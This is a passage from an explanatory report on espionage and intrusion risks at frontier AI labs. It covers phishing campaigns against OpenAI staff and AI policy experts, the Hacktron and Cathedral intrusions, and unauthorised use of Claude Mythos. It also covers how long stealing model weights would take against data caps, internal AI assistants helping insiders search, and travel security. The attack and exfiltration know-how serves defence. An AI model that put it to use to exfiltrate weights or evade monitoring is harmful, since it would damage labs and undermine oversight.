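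Paid consulting works in a similar way but lets the employee keep his job. A client might pay for a short report on the AI market, then ask for another with details that only an insider would know. Investors legitimately pay specialists for this kind of advice, so an engineer can't treat every request as suspicious. He has more reason for concern if the client won't say who will read the report, or pays far more than the public information in it is worth. No public case shows a foreign service using this method on a frontier lab's staff.

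Invitations to speak appeal to researchers, who are used to explaining their work to strangers. The host can pay for the trip, introduce the speaker to selected people and ask detailed questions after the talk. *Foreign Collection Methods*, a University of Alabama in Huntsville guide to federal reporting rules, lists seven groups of methods that foreign services used in over 80 per cent of targeting cases. These include targeting at conferences and requests from academics, but also suspicious activity on computer networks, so the figure doesn't show how often targeting happens at conferences. It also describes defence work rather than AI, though AI researchers go to at least as many conferences.

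An employee may be invited to an event that doesn't exist. In July 2025, hackers posing as the US-China Business Council invited specialists in trade and US-China relations to a closed-door briefing, according to *Going Underground*, a report by the American email security company Proofpoint. In July and August the same group posed as John Moolenaar, who chairs the congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The invitations were a way to attack the recipients' computers or accounts, so the hackers didn't have to meet the recipients or win them over.

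### Romance, bribes and pressure on relatives

OpenAI's trainers also warn about "honey pots", agents who offer sex or romance to get close to a target. In one story they tell, foreign spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he turned her away, they sent a redheaded woman, and then a young man. People who described the training to the Wall Street Journal said it implied that this could happen to OpenAI's employees. Like the playground scenario, this is a training story, not a documented attack on AI staff.

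The diplomat's visitors are easy to notice because each arrives uninvited and the spies change the bait as soon as it fails. A patient officer would do better to arrange a romantic relationship that seems to begin by chance, and let it last until questions about work feel natural. The officer could also use the affair for blackmail if the employee is married or would be ashamed of it. An employee travelling alone is easier to approach this way, but the public AI cases contain no example of it.

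There is better evidence for bribery at technology companies. Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter manager, was sentenced to 42 months in prison after taking about $300,000 from a Saudi adviser. A payment of that size would probably tempt fewer engineers at a frontier lab, where a share grant can be worth millions. It might be more tempting to an assistant or a contractor who has useful access and a much lower salary. OpenAI's trainers seem to have considered this, since they raise the possibility of compromised kitchen or cleaning staff.

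Foreign agents can put pressure on an employee through his relatives, without befriending or paying him. Someone might remind him that his parents' pensions, his sister's job or his brother's passport depend on the government at home. The threat need not be explicit, and the employee may have no grievance against his company and no wish to help the foreign state. Such pressure is hard to detect because he may fear that reporting it will harm his family or get him fired. There is no public evidence of such a threat in the Ding or Alfozan cases, so the risk to AI staff is inferred from the power that some governments have over people who live under them. That inference can't predict whether any particular employee would give in.

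### The emails to OpenAI's staff in 2024

Spear phishing uses a deceptive message, written for a particular person, to steal a password or install malicious software. It is the method used against people outside the office with the best public evidence of a suspected foreign operation against a frontier lab's staff.

Proofpoint's *Security Brief* reports that in May 2024 a group of hackers emailed fewer than ten people, all apparently connected directly to one leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* notes that campaigns this narrow are rare. The sender used a free email account, claimed to have problems with an AI tool and showed an interest in reaching "technical personnel". The email included an attachment that supposedly described the problems. Anyone who opened it would have seen an ordinary document while a hidden program gave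 the hackers control of the computer.

Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) did that October. The attachment has the same name in both accounts, so they clearly describe the same campaign. The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support. They seem to have done some research on whom to contact, though it may not have taken long, as nearly all the addresses in this group's campaigns appeared to be public. They did not try to build trust first, and relied instead on user complaints being normal at a software company.

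The attack failed, according to OpenAI, whose security team contacted the employees and found that its controls had kept the emails out of their work accounts. However, the hackers had also written to some employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters don't normally cover, and OpenAI did not explain what had happened to those messages.

The attribution to China is tentative. Cisco Talos, a security research group, had earlier suggested that Chinese-speaking operators used the hidden program, and Proofpoint also found traces of Chinese in the hackers' earlier campaigns. Proofpoint had no further intelligence to strengthen that judgement, and speaking Chinese does not show that the operators worked for the Chinese government. Proofpoint thought the hackers were likely after non-public information about generative AI, but could not link the campaign to a specific state objective with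 high confidence.

OpenAI described the attacker as a "suspected China-based adversary", relying on an assessment by a source it didn't name. The source may have been Proofpoint, which supplied the picture of the email, so the two companies' statements may amount to a single attribution. Proofpoint noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May on American plans to restrict Chinese access to AI. Such restrictions could be a motive for theft, but the news report is unlikely to have prompted the emails, because Proofpoint first observed the malicious files on the same day.

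OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used the same internet infrastructure as the hackers. Their users had asked which themes would interest government employees and requested variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI did not say who the message was for. The group was evidently interested in using job offers as bait, but this doesn't prove that it sent any to AI staff.

### The emails from a false Lynne Parker and a false Anthropic employee

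Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a more patient campaign by a group that the company calls TA419 and considers China-aligned. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that from 8 July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

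The recent campaign had fewer than ten targets, at a handful of organisations, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. The targets were experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. No published account identifies a target who worked for an AI company. The campaign is therefore evidence that spies find a senior Anthropic employee's name useful, not that they attacked Anthropic's staff.

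The July emails invited people to join a fictitious "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a fictitious Senate report. They contained no malicious link, so filters and cautious readers had little reason to suspect them. The hackers sent a link only to people who replied. It led to a fake Microsoft file-sharing page, which passed the victim's login details to the real service and could give the hackers access to the account even if the victim used a one-time code. The harmless messages built trust in a few days, while an intelligence officer does this over months of dinners. The victim also only had to sign in, without ever deciding to betray anyone.

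One target, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre, told Reuters that the email from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off". He checked with other people in the field and realised the sender was an impostor. The real Parker said he was one of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July. RBC-Ukraine reported that Proofpoint found no confirmed break-in or loss of data. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the same article mentions an infected document, whereas the more detailed accounts describe a false login page. A victim might also not know that someone else was using the account.

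Proofpoint was more confident about China's role this time. Stoxos' *Κινέζοι χάκερ προσποιήθηκαν στελέχη της Anthropic για να κλέψουν πληροφορίες* (2026), a Greek account that draws on CNN, reports that the company had high confidence. Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. The choice of targets is the weakest of the three grounds, since many governments would like to know what American AI policy will be. The other two are harder for outsiders to assess. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* describes this as the first public report on the group. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

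The group's history makes a state's involvement more likely. Since at least April 2025 it had targeted think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan, a mixture that would be less useful to a commercial thief. Mark Kelly, the Proofpoint analyst who studied the group, regards its interest in AI policy as an extension of that work, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. Proofpoint told Reuters that the targeting suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone".

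Policy staff at AI companies correspond with the same small circle of experts, so an invitation from Parker would have looked just as natural to them. Proofpoint expects the group to keep impersonating real specialists.

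## What can an intruder reach through one employee's account or laptop?

An intruder who takes over an employee's account can generally open whatever that employee can, so the company's losses depend mainly on how much it lets that employee see. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the risks Anthropic listed when it registered to sell shares to the public include insiders, people hired under a false identity, and employees whom outsiders pressure into sharing data. Limiting what each employee can open reduces the damage in all these cases, and also when a hacker steals an innocent employee's password.

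An employee's laptop contains the files he has saved, and it may still be signed in to the company's systems. His account gives access to the company's servers, and many technology companies let a single login open email, chat and code. An engineer at a customer's site can therefore work as he would at his own desk, but someone who steals his login may be able to reach the same systems.

### Open access and least privilege

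Under open access, employees can read most of what their colleagues write. The company keeps its code in one shared repository, discusses its work in chat channels that any employee can join, and may have an AI search tool that covers both. Under least privilege, the company limits access to the same material by job. A salesperson can't find a training method by searching, so a thief who has the salesperson's password can't either.

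The number of employees who can open a document matters because a thief needs only one of their accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 1 in 500 chance of losing control of their account in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 employees can open a research note, the chance that at least one of their accounts is compromised that year is 1 − (499/500)^1,000, or about 86 per cent. If only 20 can open it, the chance is about 4 per cent. A determined thief would target those 20, but he would first have to find out who they were, and he could no longer get the note through just any careless employee.

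Restrictions can also hinder research. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work freely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs, according to a Reuters article that NDTV republished in November 2026. A researcher who can't see another team's results may repeat a failed experiment or miss a mistake he would otherwise have spotted at once.

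Both companies have nevertheless announced limits. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported in 2025 that Anthropic would introduce several clearance levels for its staff and sets of permissions for each role. These clearance levels are the company's own and are separate from government security clearances. A corrected version, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, explained that some of the measures first reported as new dated from the previous October. According to Ferra.ru's 2025 Russian report *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*, only selected OpenAI employees could discuss the o1 model during its development, and only in some parts of the office.

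### What OpenAI's staff could read

Rules for one secret model may not cover a company's everyday code and conversations. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that most of the company's code sat in one shared repository. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some employees worried that a motivated outsider could find crucial information there.

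OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. The company and one of the five people also said that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work.

The two accounts are mostly consistent. The first describes a large shared store, and according to the second, the most valuable things are kept elsewhere. It is unclear how much an outsider could learn from the rest. A state that wanted to train better models might get a good deal from ordinary engineering code, such as the programs that keep thousands of chips busy, even without the weights. Linwei Ding took mostly that kind of material from Google. The five people spoke anonymously, and part of what they described was past practice, so their account can't show exactly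 what an OpenAI engineer can open today.

The hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging system in early 2023 took details about its GPT-4 model, according to the Reuters article, although OpenAI said he had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish summary of the New York Times' reporting, says the messaging system was separate from OpenAI's other internal systems and the hacker got no logins for those. The separation did not protect technical details that employees had already posted in company-wide channels.

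### The Hacktron intrusion at OpenAI

In 2026 two groups of outside security researchers got into a frontier lab's systems and told the company how they had done it. Many companies invite such attempts through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws and sets rules for how they may search.

Hacktron AI, a small security company, broke into OpenAI in July. Its three researchers started from OpenAI's public developer forum and needed less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 worth of AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They got into some employees' accounts for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Through those accounts they reached the company's internal code on 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They proved their access by proposing a harmless change to the code.

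The researchers say they then stopped, without studying or downloading the code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company had thanked them and taken steps to make similar attacks less likely. Neither OpenAI nor Hacktron has said that the researchers reached any model weights.

Employees connect AI tools to the company's code for help with programming, so an intruder who takes over an employee's account for such a tool may also get that employee's access to the code. A security team that treats a chatbot login as minor would underestimate the damage. Hacktron's researchers say they read nothing, which only OpenAI's logs could confirm, but they had good reason to behave, since they wanted the bounty and were about to publish under their own names.

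Other researchers may have gained similar access. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that independent researchers had found bugs in recent months that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and flaws that would have exposed the company's code. The researchers said OpenAI disregarded them at first. Some of the flaws they reported may be the same ones Hacktron found.

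### Cathedral's disputed report on Anthropic

The second group was Cathedral Systems, a start-up a few months old whose founders had worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. It told Anthropic in early October that it had entered the company's internal systems, and the Washington Post made this public on 26 October. Cathedral used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, to exploit flaws in business software that Anthropic and thousands of other companies buy for sales and administration.

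The agents needed less than 12 hours, but Cathedral's human researchers had already spent several days trying and failing to get in, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said the researchers had been attacking its own software and turned to other companies' products only when that failed. If so, Anthropic's own defences held up better than its suppliers' did, though the intruders still got in.

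Cathedral and Anthropic give different accounts of what Cathedral reached. In a draft report, Cathedral listed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including some about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not confirm the kinds of information on Cathedral's list.

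Anthropic didn't publicly deny the Slack messages either. They matter most to a state that wants algorithmic secrets, because a discussion of an unreleased model could reveal a method. Salaries and job offers are more useful for choosing someone to recruit, since they show who earns less than their colleagues and who might soon leave.

An Anthropic spokesperson also said that the company's monitoring had picked up part of the intrusion before Cathedral's report arrived, and that the company "shut off their access the same day", according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The statement doesn't make clear whether "the same day" means the day of the first alert or the day of the report. If it means the day of the report, Cathedral may have kept its access for some time after the alert. Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone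 else had used the flaws. It switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia, which summarised the Post's article.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. A company that has let a tester in needs a full list of what he opened and changed. Without one, it can't tell his traces from a real attacker's or be sure that it has closed every route. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. That doesn't quite answer the accusation, because a tester can open very little and still fail to report some of it. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare Cathedral's records with Anthropic's, and neither company has published its own.

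Cathedral has a strong commercial interest in an alarming report. It sells cybersecurity to companies and the American government, has contracts with three federal agencies, and has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Its board includes Marc Andreessen, the investor who had assumed that China was getting nightly downloads of the labs' research. On 3 November, about a week after the Post's article, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences, in a statement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for critical findings, with up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. In TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, praises OpenAI for "setting an important example".

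Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a strong reason to make the incident sound small. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings at the Post's request. According to Infobae, he said that the researchers had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. His opinion supports Cathedral on how serious the flaws were, but it doesn't resolve the argument over the bounty rules. Neither intrusion settles whether a lab's security is adequate against a state, because neither group was trying to steal weights or stay hidden for months.

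### Using a model without copying it

An intruder can also use an account to run a restricted model without getting its weights. In April 2026 a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used his access to reach Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. A small group of unauthorised people then used it too, reportedly for simple tasks such as building websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

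Anthropic could end this kind of access by closing the route, but it could never recall a stolen copy. The group seems to have understood that its access could be cut off, since it reportedly avoided cybersecurity questions to keep Anthropic from noticing it. Even temporary access can be serious, because a state could use it to search for flaws in a rival's networks. The case also shows that the account that gives access may belong to someone the lab doesn't employ.

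### How long does it take to copy a model?

The faster a thief's connection, the less protection the size of the weights gives. The leading American labs don't generally publish the size of their best models, but the French company Mistral says Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model is about 1.05 terabytes.

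Network speeds are measured in bits, and a byte has eight of them, so the thief has to move 8.4 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, this takes 8,400 seconds, or 2 hours and 20 minutes. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, it takes 840,000 seconds, or nearly 10 days. A research note of 100 kilobytes is 800,000 bits and takes 0.08 seconds at the slower speed. The table also includes a collection of 1,255 such notes, the number of documents prosecutors counted in the Ding case. The size of 100 kilobytes per document is an assumption.

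| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One research note | 100 kilobytes | under a thousandth of a second | 0.08 seconds |
| 1,255 such notes | about 126 megabytes | 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Weights of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model | 1.05 terabytes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 9 days 17 hours |

These times assume a steady connection that nobody else is using. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the time for the weights, and compressing each one to half a byte would halve it. A thief who could send parts of the file from ten machines at once, each at full speed, would need a tenth of the time. A company should therefore limit the total flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, as well as the flow from each employee's laptop.

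A company can also cap the amount of data that leaves in a day. With a cap of 10 gigabytes, stealing the weights would take 105 days, but the thief could send out 100,000 research notes every day without reaching the cap. A cap low enough to stop a single note would also stop nearly every email attachment. A transfer that runs for days gives the security team many more chances to notice it than one that ends before anyone can read an alert. The delay helps only if someone is watching, though, and Ding's uploads went unnoticed for 19 months.

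Ferra.ru reported in 2025 that OpenAI keeps critical systems offline and blocks any internet connection it has not approved, which goes further than slowing traffic down. Blocking unknown destinations makes it harder to send out a file of any size. But employees still need some approved services to do their jobs, and a thief can hide a short description of an algorithm among their ordinary messages, or read it on the screen and remember it. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore slow the theft of weights but do very little to stop the theft of algorithmic secrets. To protect those secrets, a company has to control who can read them.

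### How AI assistants help a thief search, and investigators catch him

A large, disorganised collection of documents used to offer some protection. The people who spoke to Reuters described OpenAI's monorepo as dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

An internal AI assistant makes this easier still. It searches the company's documents and chats for passages relevant to an employee's question and writes an answer from them. Slack's assistant, for example, draws on the public channels in a company's workspace, according to SC Media's 2024 article *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. An insider can ask such a tool in ordinary English which teams are working on a problem and what they have tried, without knowing which channel to read or what a project's code name means.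 Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan used OpenAI's internal tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

An assistant that obeys each employee's permissions shows him only documents he could already open, but it makes careless permissions more dangerous because it can find documents he might never have come across. An assistant with wider access than the person asking is worse, because it could summarise a correctly restricted folder for anyone who asks. To apply least privilege, the company has to check the permissions of the person asking before the assistant searches, and remove any passages he isn't allowed to read before the assistant writes its answer.

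The same tools can leave unusually good evidence. An ordinary access log records that an engineer opened a file at a certain time, which he can often explain innocently, while a question typed into an assistant records what he wanted to know, in his own words and with a date. In the Ding case, a question about how a stolen file might help a Chinese state project, typed on the day Ding copied the file, might have supplied the evidence of intent that the judge found missing.

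Investigators would still have to compare the chatbot questions with the employee's usual work and with other records, such as where he was at the time. An employee who asks about an executive's trip may be planning a meeting or may just be nosy, and a hacker's questions appear under the name of the employee whose account he has taken over. A careful insider can also use a private chatbot account, whose records his employer doesn't hold.

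Logs of an employee's conversations with AI tools are worth stealing because they may contain unreleased code and descriptions of problems he is stuck on. A company therefore has to restrict access to them as carefully as it restricts access to the documents. It also has to review the logs promptly. Alfozan's alleged questions to AI tools began more than six weeks before OpenAI found the recorder, and there is no public sign that anyone had flagged them by then.

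## How are employees protected when they travel or work away from the office?

Companies protect travelling employees mainly by limiting the data and access they take with them. If an engineer leaves her usual laptop at home and her account can open only one customer's files that week, someone who searches her hotel room can get only those files. Government agencies in several countries recommend this, along with precautions for borders, hotels and the return home. The frontier labs have published very little about which of these steps they take.

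Some of the official advice is old. The FBI's *Safety and Security for the Business Professional Traveling Abroad* (2024) still covers pocket organisers from before smartphones. In March 2026 the bureau added a video series on travel to China, according to NTD's *FBI Warns Americans About Safety Risks When Traveling to China* (2026). The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence offers a shorter, undated list in *Counterintelligence Tips*. In Britain, the National Protective Security Authority wrote *Countries and Conferences* (2024) for academics, and it releases its more specialised Smart Traveller advice only on request. None of these documents gives figures for how often travellers lose data, so they are better evidence of what security services can do than of what usually happens.

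### Before the trip

A company can start by asking whether a trip is necessary. The British government's *Overseas travel advice* suggests that employers consider a video conference instead. An engineer who fixes a customer's system remotely doesn't have to hand a laptop to a customs officer. But some customers may run their AI on a network with no outside connection, which someone has to work on in person.

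If the trip goes ahead, the company rates the destination's risk. The University of Edinburgh's *Before you go* names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as high-risk countries, and its advice also covers people who only pass through them. A short list is easy to apply but can make other countries seem safer than they are. ODNI warns that adversaries may target travellers even in a friendly country. Saudi Arabia isn't on Edinburgh's list, although Saudi officials recruited an insider at Twitter.

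The rating should also depend on the traveller. The Queensland Government's *Managing cyber risks in overseas travel factsheet* recommends special procedures, whatever the destination, for staff who have privileged access to systems or who are likely targets. A researcher with access to training code may be a more valuable target in Singapore than an events manager in Moscow. Jisc's *Cyber-secure international travel* points out that the people most likely to travel are often the most likely targets. Companies can't solve this by sending only people with little access, because customers who pay for an expert want to meet one.

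Some employees face more danger than others in the same place. The NPSA tells managers that nationals of a country with weaker legal rights may be more vulnerable when they travel, and that managers owe them a duty of care if they might face duress. The US State Department now marks some countries with a "D" for the risk of wrongful detention, according to ClearanceJobs. A company can send someone else or hold the meeting in another country. But if employees who decline a trip lose a promotion or a client, they have a reason to keep quiet about relatives or earlier trouble with the authorities.

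Before an employee travels, the company can suspend any access she won't need, so that a thief who gets into her account can't reach the rest of the network. Google did this automatically in some countries, according to the Ding indictment. But the company has to know where its employees are, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China, which made him appear to be at the office. A colleague may also email a blocked file to a traveler who urgently needs it to meet a deadline.

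A loaner device is a laptop or phone that the company keeps for travel and sets up from scratch for each trip. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2010) publishes a list of preparations, last updated in March 2024. Technicians install the latest security fixes, remove all data the traveller doesn't need, encrypt the device, record its serial number and make sure they can erase it remotely. They can also put tamper seals over the drive bays and sockets so the traveller can see whether someone has opened them. The agency recommends new accounts as well as new devices.

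Someone who copies the data on a laptop lent for a trip gets a few days' work instead of years of saved files and messages. Most of this protection is lost if the traveller signs in to her usual accounts, because the laptop may then download all her mail and documents. Taking her own phone also weakens the protection, and an Australian agency advises against it.

The Australian agency wants every device that travels to be encrypted, which scrambles the contents of its disk so that nobody can read them without a key. But ODNI's *Travel Tips*, an older list that the office has archived, warns that customs officials in some countries may not let a traveller in with encrypted information. For its four high-risk countries, Edinburgh lends staff an unencrypted laptop and advises them to work only online. The University of Exeter's *Cybersecurity & Travel Guidance* also warns staff that they may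 have to use web-based services there instead of programs on the laptop. Working online keeps the files on the university's servers, but someone who takes over the laptop while its owner is logged in can still read whatever the owner can. An AI company would have to decide which work, if any, it can safely do this way.

The last step is a briefing on the traveller's particular destination. It should cover the local rules on encryption, whom to call if an official takes her laptop, and which subjects she mustn't discuss, and it works only if she follows it.

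Wei Sun, an engineer at Raytheon, an American defence contractor, told the company that he planned to take his work laptop abroad. He had worked there for ten years and held a security clearance, and the laptop contained sensitive material on missile programmes. Raytheon officials warned him that taking it abroad would break company policy and federal law, according to Proto Thema, a Greek newspaper that summarised reporting by Quartz. He took the laptop to China anyway. Raytheon was right to warn him, but it had left him with the laptop. An employer can collect the laptop before the flight, or set it to lock itself if it connects from abroad. Taking the files out of the country was itself the violation, so the case doesn't show that anyone in China read them.

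### At the border, in the hotel and in meetings

The NPSA warns that customs officers in some countries can legally take a laptop and copy everything on it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2021) advises travellers to turn their devices off before they reach customs. A sleeping laptop generally keeps its disk encryption key in memory, where a skilled examiner might find it. In a travel guide for company directors, Bassill also suggests disabling face and fingerprint unlocking at the border. Otherwise, an officer could unlock a phone by holding it up to its owner's face.

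Neither precaution helps if the officer demands the password. Britain's Ministry of Justice tells its staff not to risk their safety when they carry devices abroad, so a traveller may have to unlock the laptop. She should then tell her company at once so that it can close the account. ODNI advises her to assume that the device is compromised. The law firm Fisher Phillips warns employers that they may also have to disclose an outsider's access to a device as a data breach, which is a good reason to keep customers' records off it.

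Once travellers have crossed the border, the main rule is to keep their devices within reach. Hotel safes don't help much, because staff can open them with a master key or an override code, according to ProtectUK, a British police website. The Australian agency advises travellers never to keep a password or login token in the same bag as the laptop it unlocks. The FBI describes an airport theft in which one thief went through security ahead of a traveller, and a second then held up the queue by setting off the metal detector. Meanwhile, the first thief took the traveller's laptop from the far end of the X-ray machine.

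However, a traveller can't keep her laptop with her at every moment of a week-long trip. She has to sleep and eat, and a customer with a secure site may make visitors leave their phones in a locker. Tamper seals may show that someone opened the laptop's case while she was away, but they won't show malicious software that arrived over a network, and a skilled team might replace a broken seal.

Security agencies distrust hotel rooms. Travellers have told the FBI that someone searched their rooms and belongings while they were out, sometimes without trying to hide it. A DSS brochure, *Foreign Travel Vulnerability*, warns that in countries with very active security services, officials may record everything a visitor does in her room and later use it to recruit her. NTNU, a Norwegian university, reports in *Information security while travelling* that it has seen attempts to compromise its own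 staff on trips, though it gives no details there. The safest course is to make no sensitive calls from the room. That is hard for an engineer in the Gulf, where it is already evening when her colleagues in California start work.

Hotel Wi-Fi is also risky, since security services control some of these networks and criminals can intercept others. The usual protection is a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts everything that passes between the laptop and the company, so whoever runs the Wi-Fi sees only scrambled data. A VPN can't protect a laptop that already contains spyware, because the spyware reads messages before the VPN encrypts them. Local law may also weaken this protection. The NPSA says countries normally permit VPNs but require users to give the police access on request. In Russia, every communications provider must install equipment that lets the security service monitor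 traffic without telling the provider what it collects.

Phones need separate precautions. The FBI warns that security services can turn on a phone's microphone even when its owner thinks the phone is off. ODNI used to recommend taking out the battery, but most current phones don't allow this, so the equivalent now is to leave the phone outside the meeting. ODNI also warns that airport charging points can extract data or install malicious software, though it gives no examples. Travelers can avoid these charging points at almost no cost by carrying a charger and using only ordinary power sockets, but the Australian agency advises against wall outlet charging ports too.

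In meetings, the greatest danger is often what the traveller says. The NPSA recommends that researchers decide beforehand which subjects they can discuss, and refuse politely but firmly if someone presses them to go further. This protects against curious customers as well as trained intelligence officers. It works less well for forward deployed engineers, whose job is to explain how to get the best results from a model. They need examples of what counts as secret, because a general instruction to be careful could cover nearly everything they know.

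The NPSA notes that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 allows intelligence agencies to compel organisations and individuals to help them. Even an honest Chinese client might therefore have to hand over a visitor's documents, and a confidentiality agreement gives little protection against this.

Finally, travellers report unusual contacts and incidents so that their company can compare them with other employees' reports. The FBI describes a case in which a stranger handed an American a letter, then ran away when he tried to give it back. That evening, national security officers came to reprimand the American for accepting it. An employee in this position may be too embarrassed or frightened to tell his employer, particularly if he expects to be blamed. Companies can reduce this problem by making it clear that employees won't lose their jobs for promptly reporting a mistake.

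### After the trip

When she gets back, the traveller should hand her laptop to the security team before connecting it to the company's network. ODNI warns that malicious software can spread from a returning device to the networks at home or work. She should also change her passwords on a different machine, because any spyware on the laptop could record the new ones too.

The security team then asks her what happened on the trip, such as whether an official took the laptop out of sight, or whether she left her phone in a locker or lent someone her charger. These answers matter because an examination of the device may find nothing. The FBI says that foreign contacts often get in touch after a trip, so the debriefing should also cover people she expects to hear from.

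Inspecting a device may show whether someone attacked it, but a company has to do this before wiping the device, because wiping destroys the evidence along with most malicious software. Neither step will bring back data that someone has already copied. Some attacks change a device's firmware, the basic software built into its components, and can survive an ordinary wipe. If there is serious doubt about the firmware or hardware, the Australian agency recommends using the device only for work that puts no sensitive data at risk.

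The agency also warns that scrapping devices can be a heavy financial burden. But American officials leaving Beijing with President Trump in May 2026 collected their delegation's disposable "burner" phones, along with badges and pins from their Chinese hosts, before anyone boarded Air Force One, according to an AFP report in The News International (2026). A frontier lab could afford to use disposable devices too. Scrapping a $2,000 laptop after each of 500 risky trips a year would cost $1 million, and Mint reported that investors expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The bigger burden for such a company is probably the time its engineers lose with unfamiliar, half-empty machines.

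Monitoring the traveller's account can reveal a theft that the inspection missed. The Australian agency advises companies to look for failed logins that use recently replaced passwords. If someone tries the old password a week after the trip, that person may have stolen it abroad. A failed login may have an innocent cause, though, such as a tablet at the traveller's home that still has the old password saved. The FBI also recommends that the traveller review her account's recent activity with a security officer, who should investigate any access she can't explain.

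These checks are easy to forget after a holiday, because the company didn't arrange the trip. UK Government Security's *Travel Securely this Summer* tells civil servants not to take official devices abroad without checking their department's policy. A lab could have the same rule, but its engineers then couldn't fix urgent faults while on holiday.

### What the labs tell their staff

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have published their travel rules, so outsiders can't tell whether an OpenAI engineer who flies to Riyadh gets a loaner laptop, or whether anyone inspects it afterwards. OpenAI has confirmed only that it has a security team with experience in physical security, insider risk, information security and related fields.

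People familiar with OpenAI's training described its everyday rules to the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint republished. The company tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport so that their displays are hard to read from the side, and to wipe whiteboards after using them. Managers or colleagues often repeat these instructions, including on Slack. No one has described Anthropic's or Google's rules in the same detail.

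These measures are cheap and mostly protect against strangers who don't yet know whom to target. A stranger in a café can't identify an OpenAI employee by her jacket if it has no logo, but he may still find her name and employer on a professional networking site. A privacy screen doesn't stop someone directly behind her from reading her display. Erasing a whiteboard after a meeting keeps cleaners from reading the notes, but doesn't prevent a colleague from photographing them during the meeting.

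Companies also search their own rooms for listening devices. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would sweep its offices, and OpenAI found the recorder behind its conference-room television in a routine check. A search can catch a device nobody suspected, but a recorder installed the next morning can run until the following search. A company also can't easily search a customer's meeting room or an employee's kitchen.

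### Lost laptops and working from home

Employees working at home are less exposed to searches by foreign customs officers but have little of the office's physical protection. Family members and visitors may see a screen or overhear a call, and the company doesn't control the Wi-Fi. It can require staff to use a company laptop, lock it when they leave the room and take confidential calls in private, but it has no reasonable way to check whether they do. In a café, someone at the next table can listen to a conversation, and encryption doesn't prevent that, so the simplest rule is not to discuss unpublished work there.

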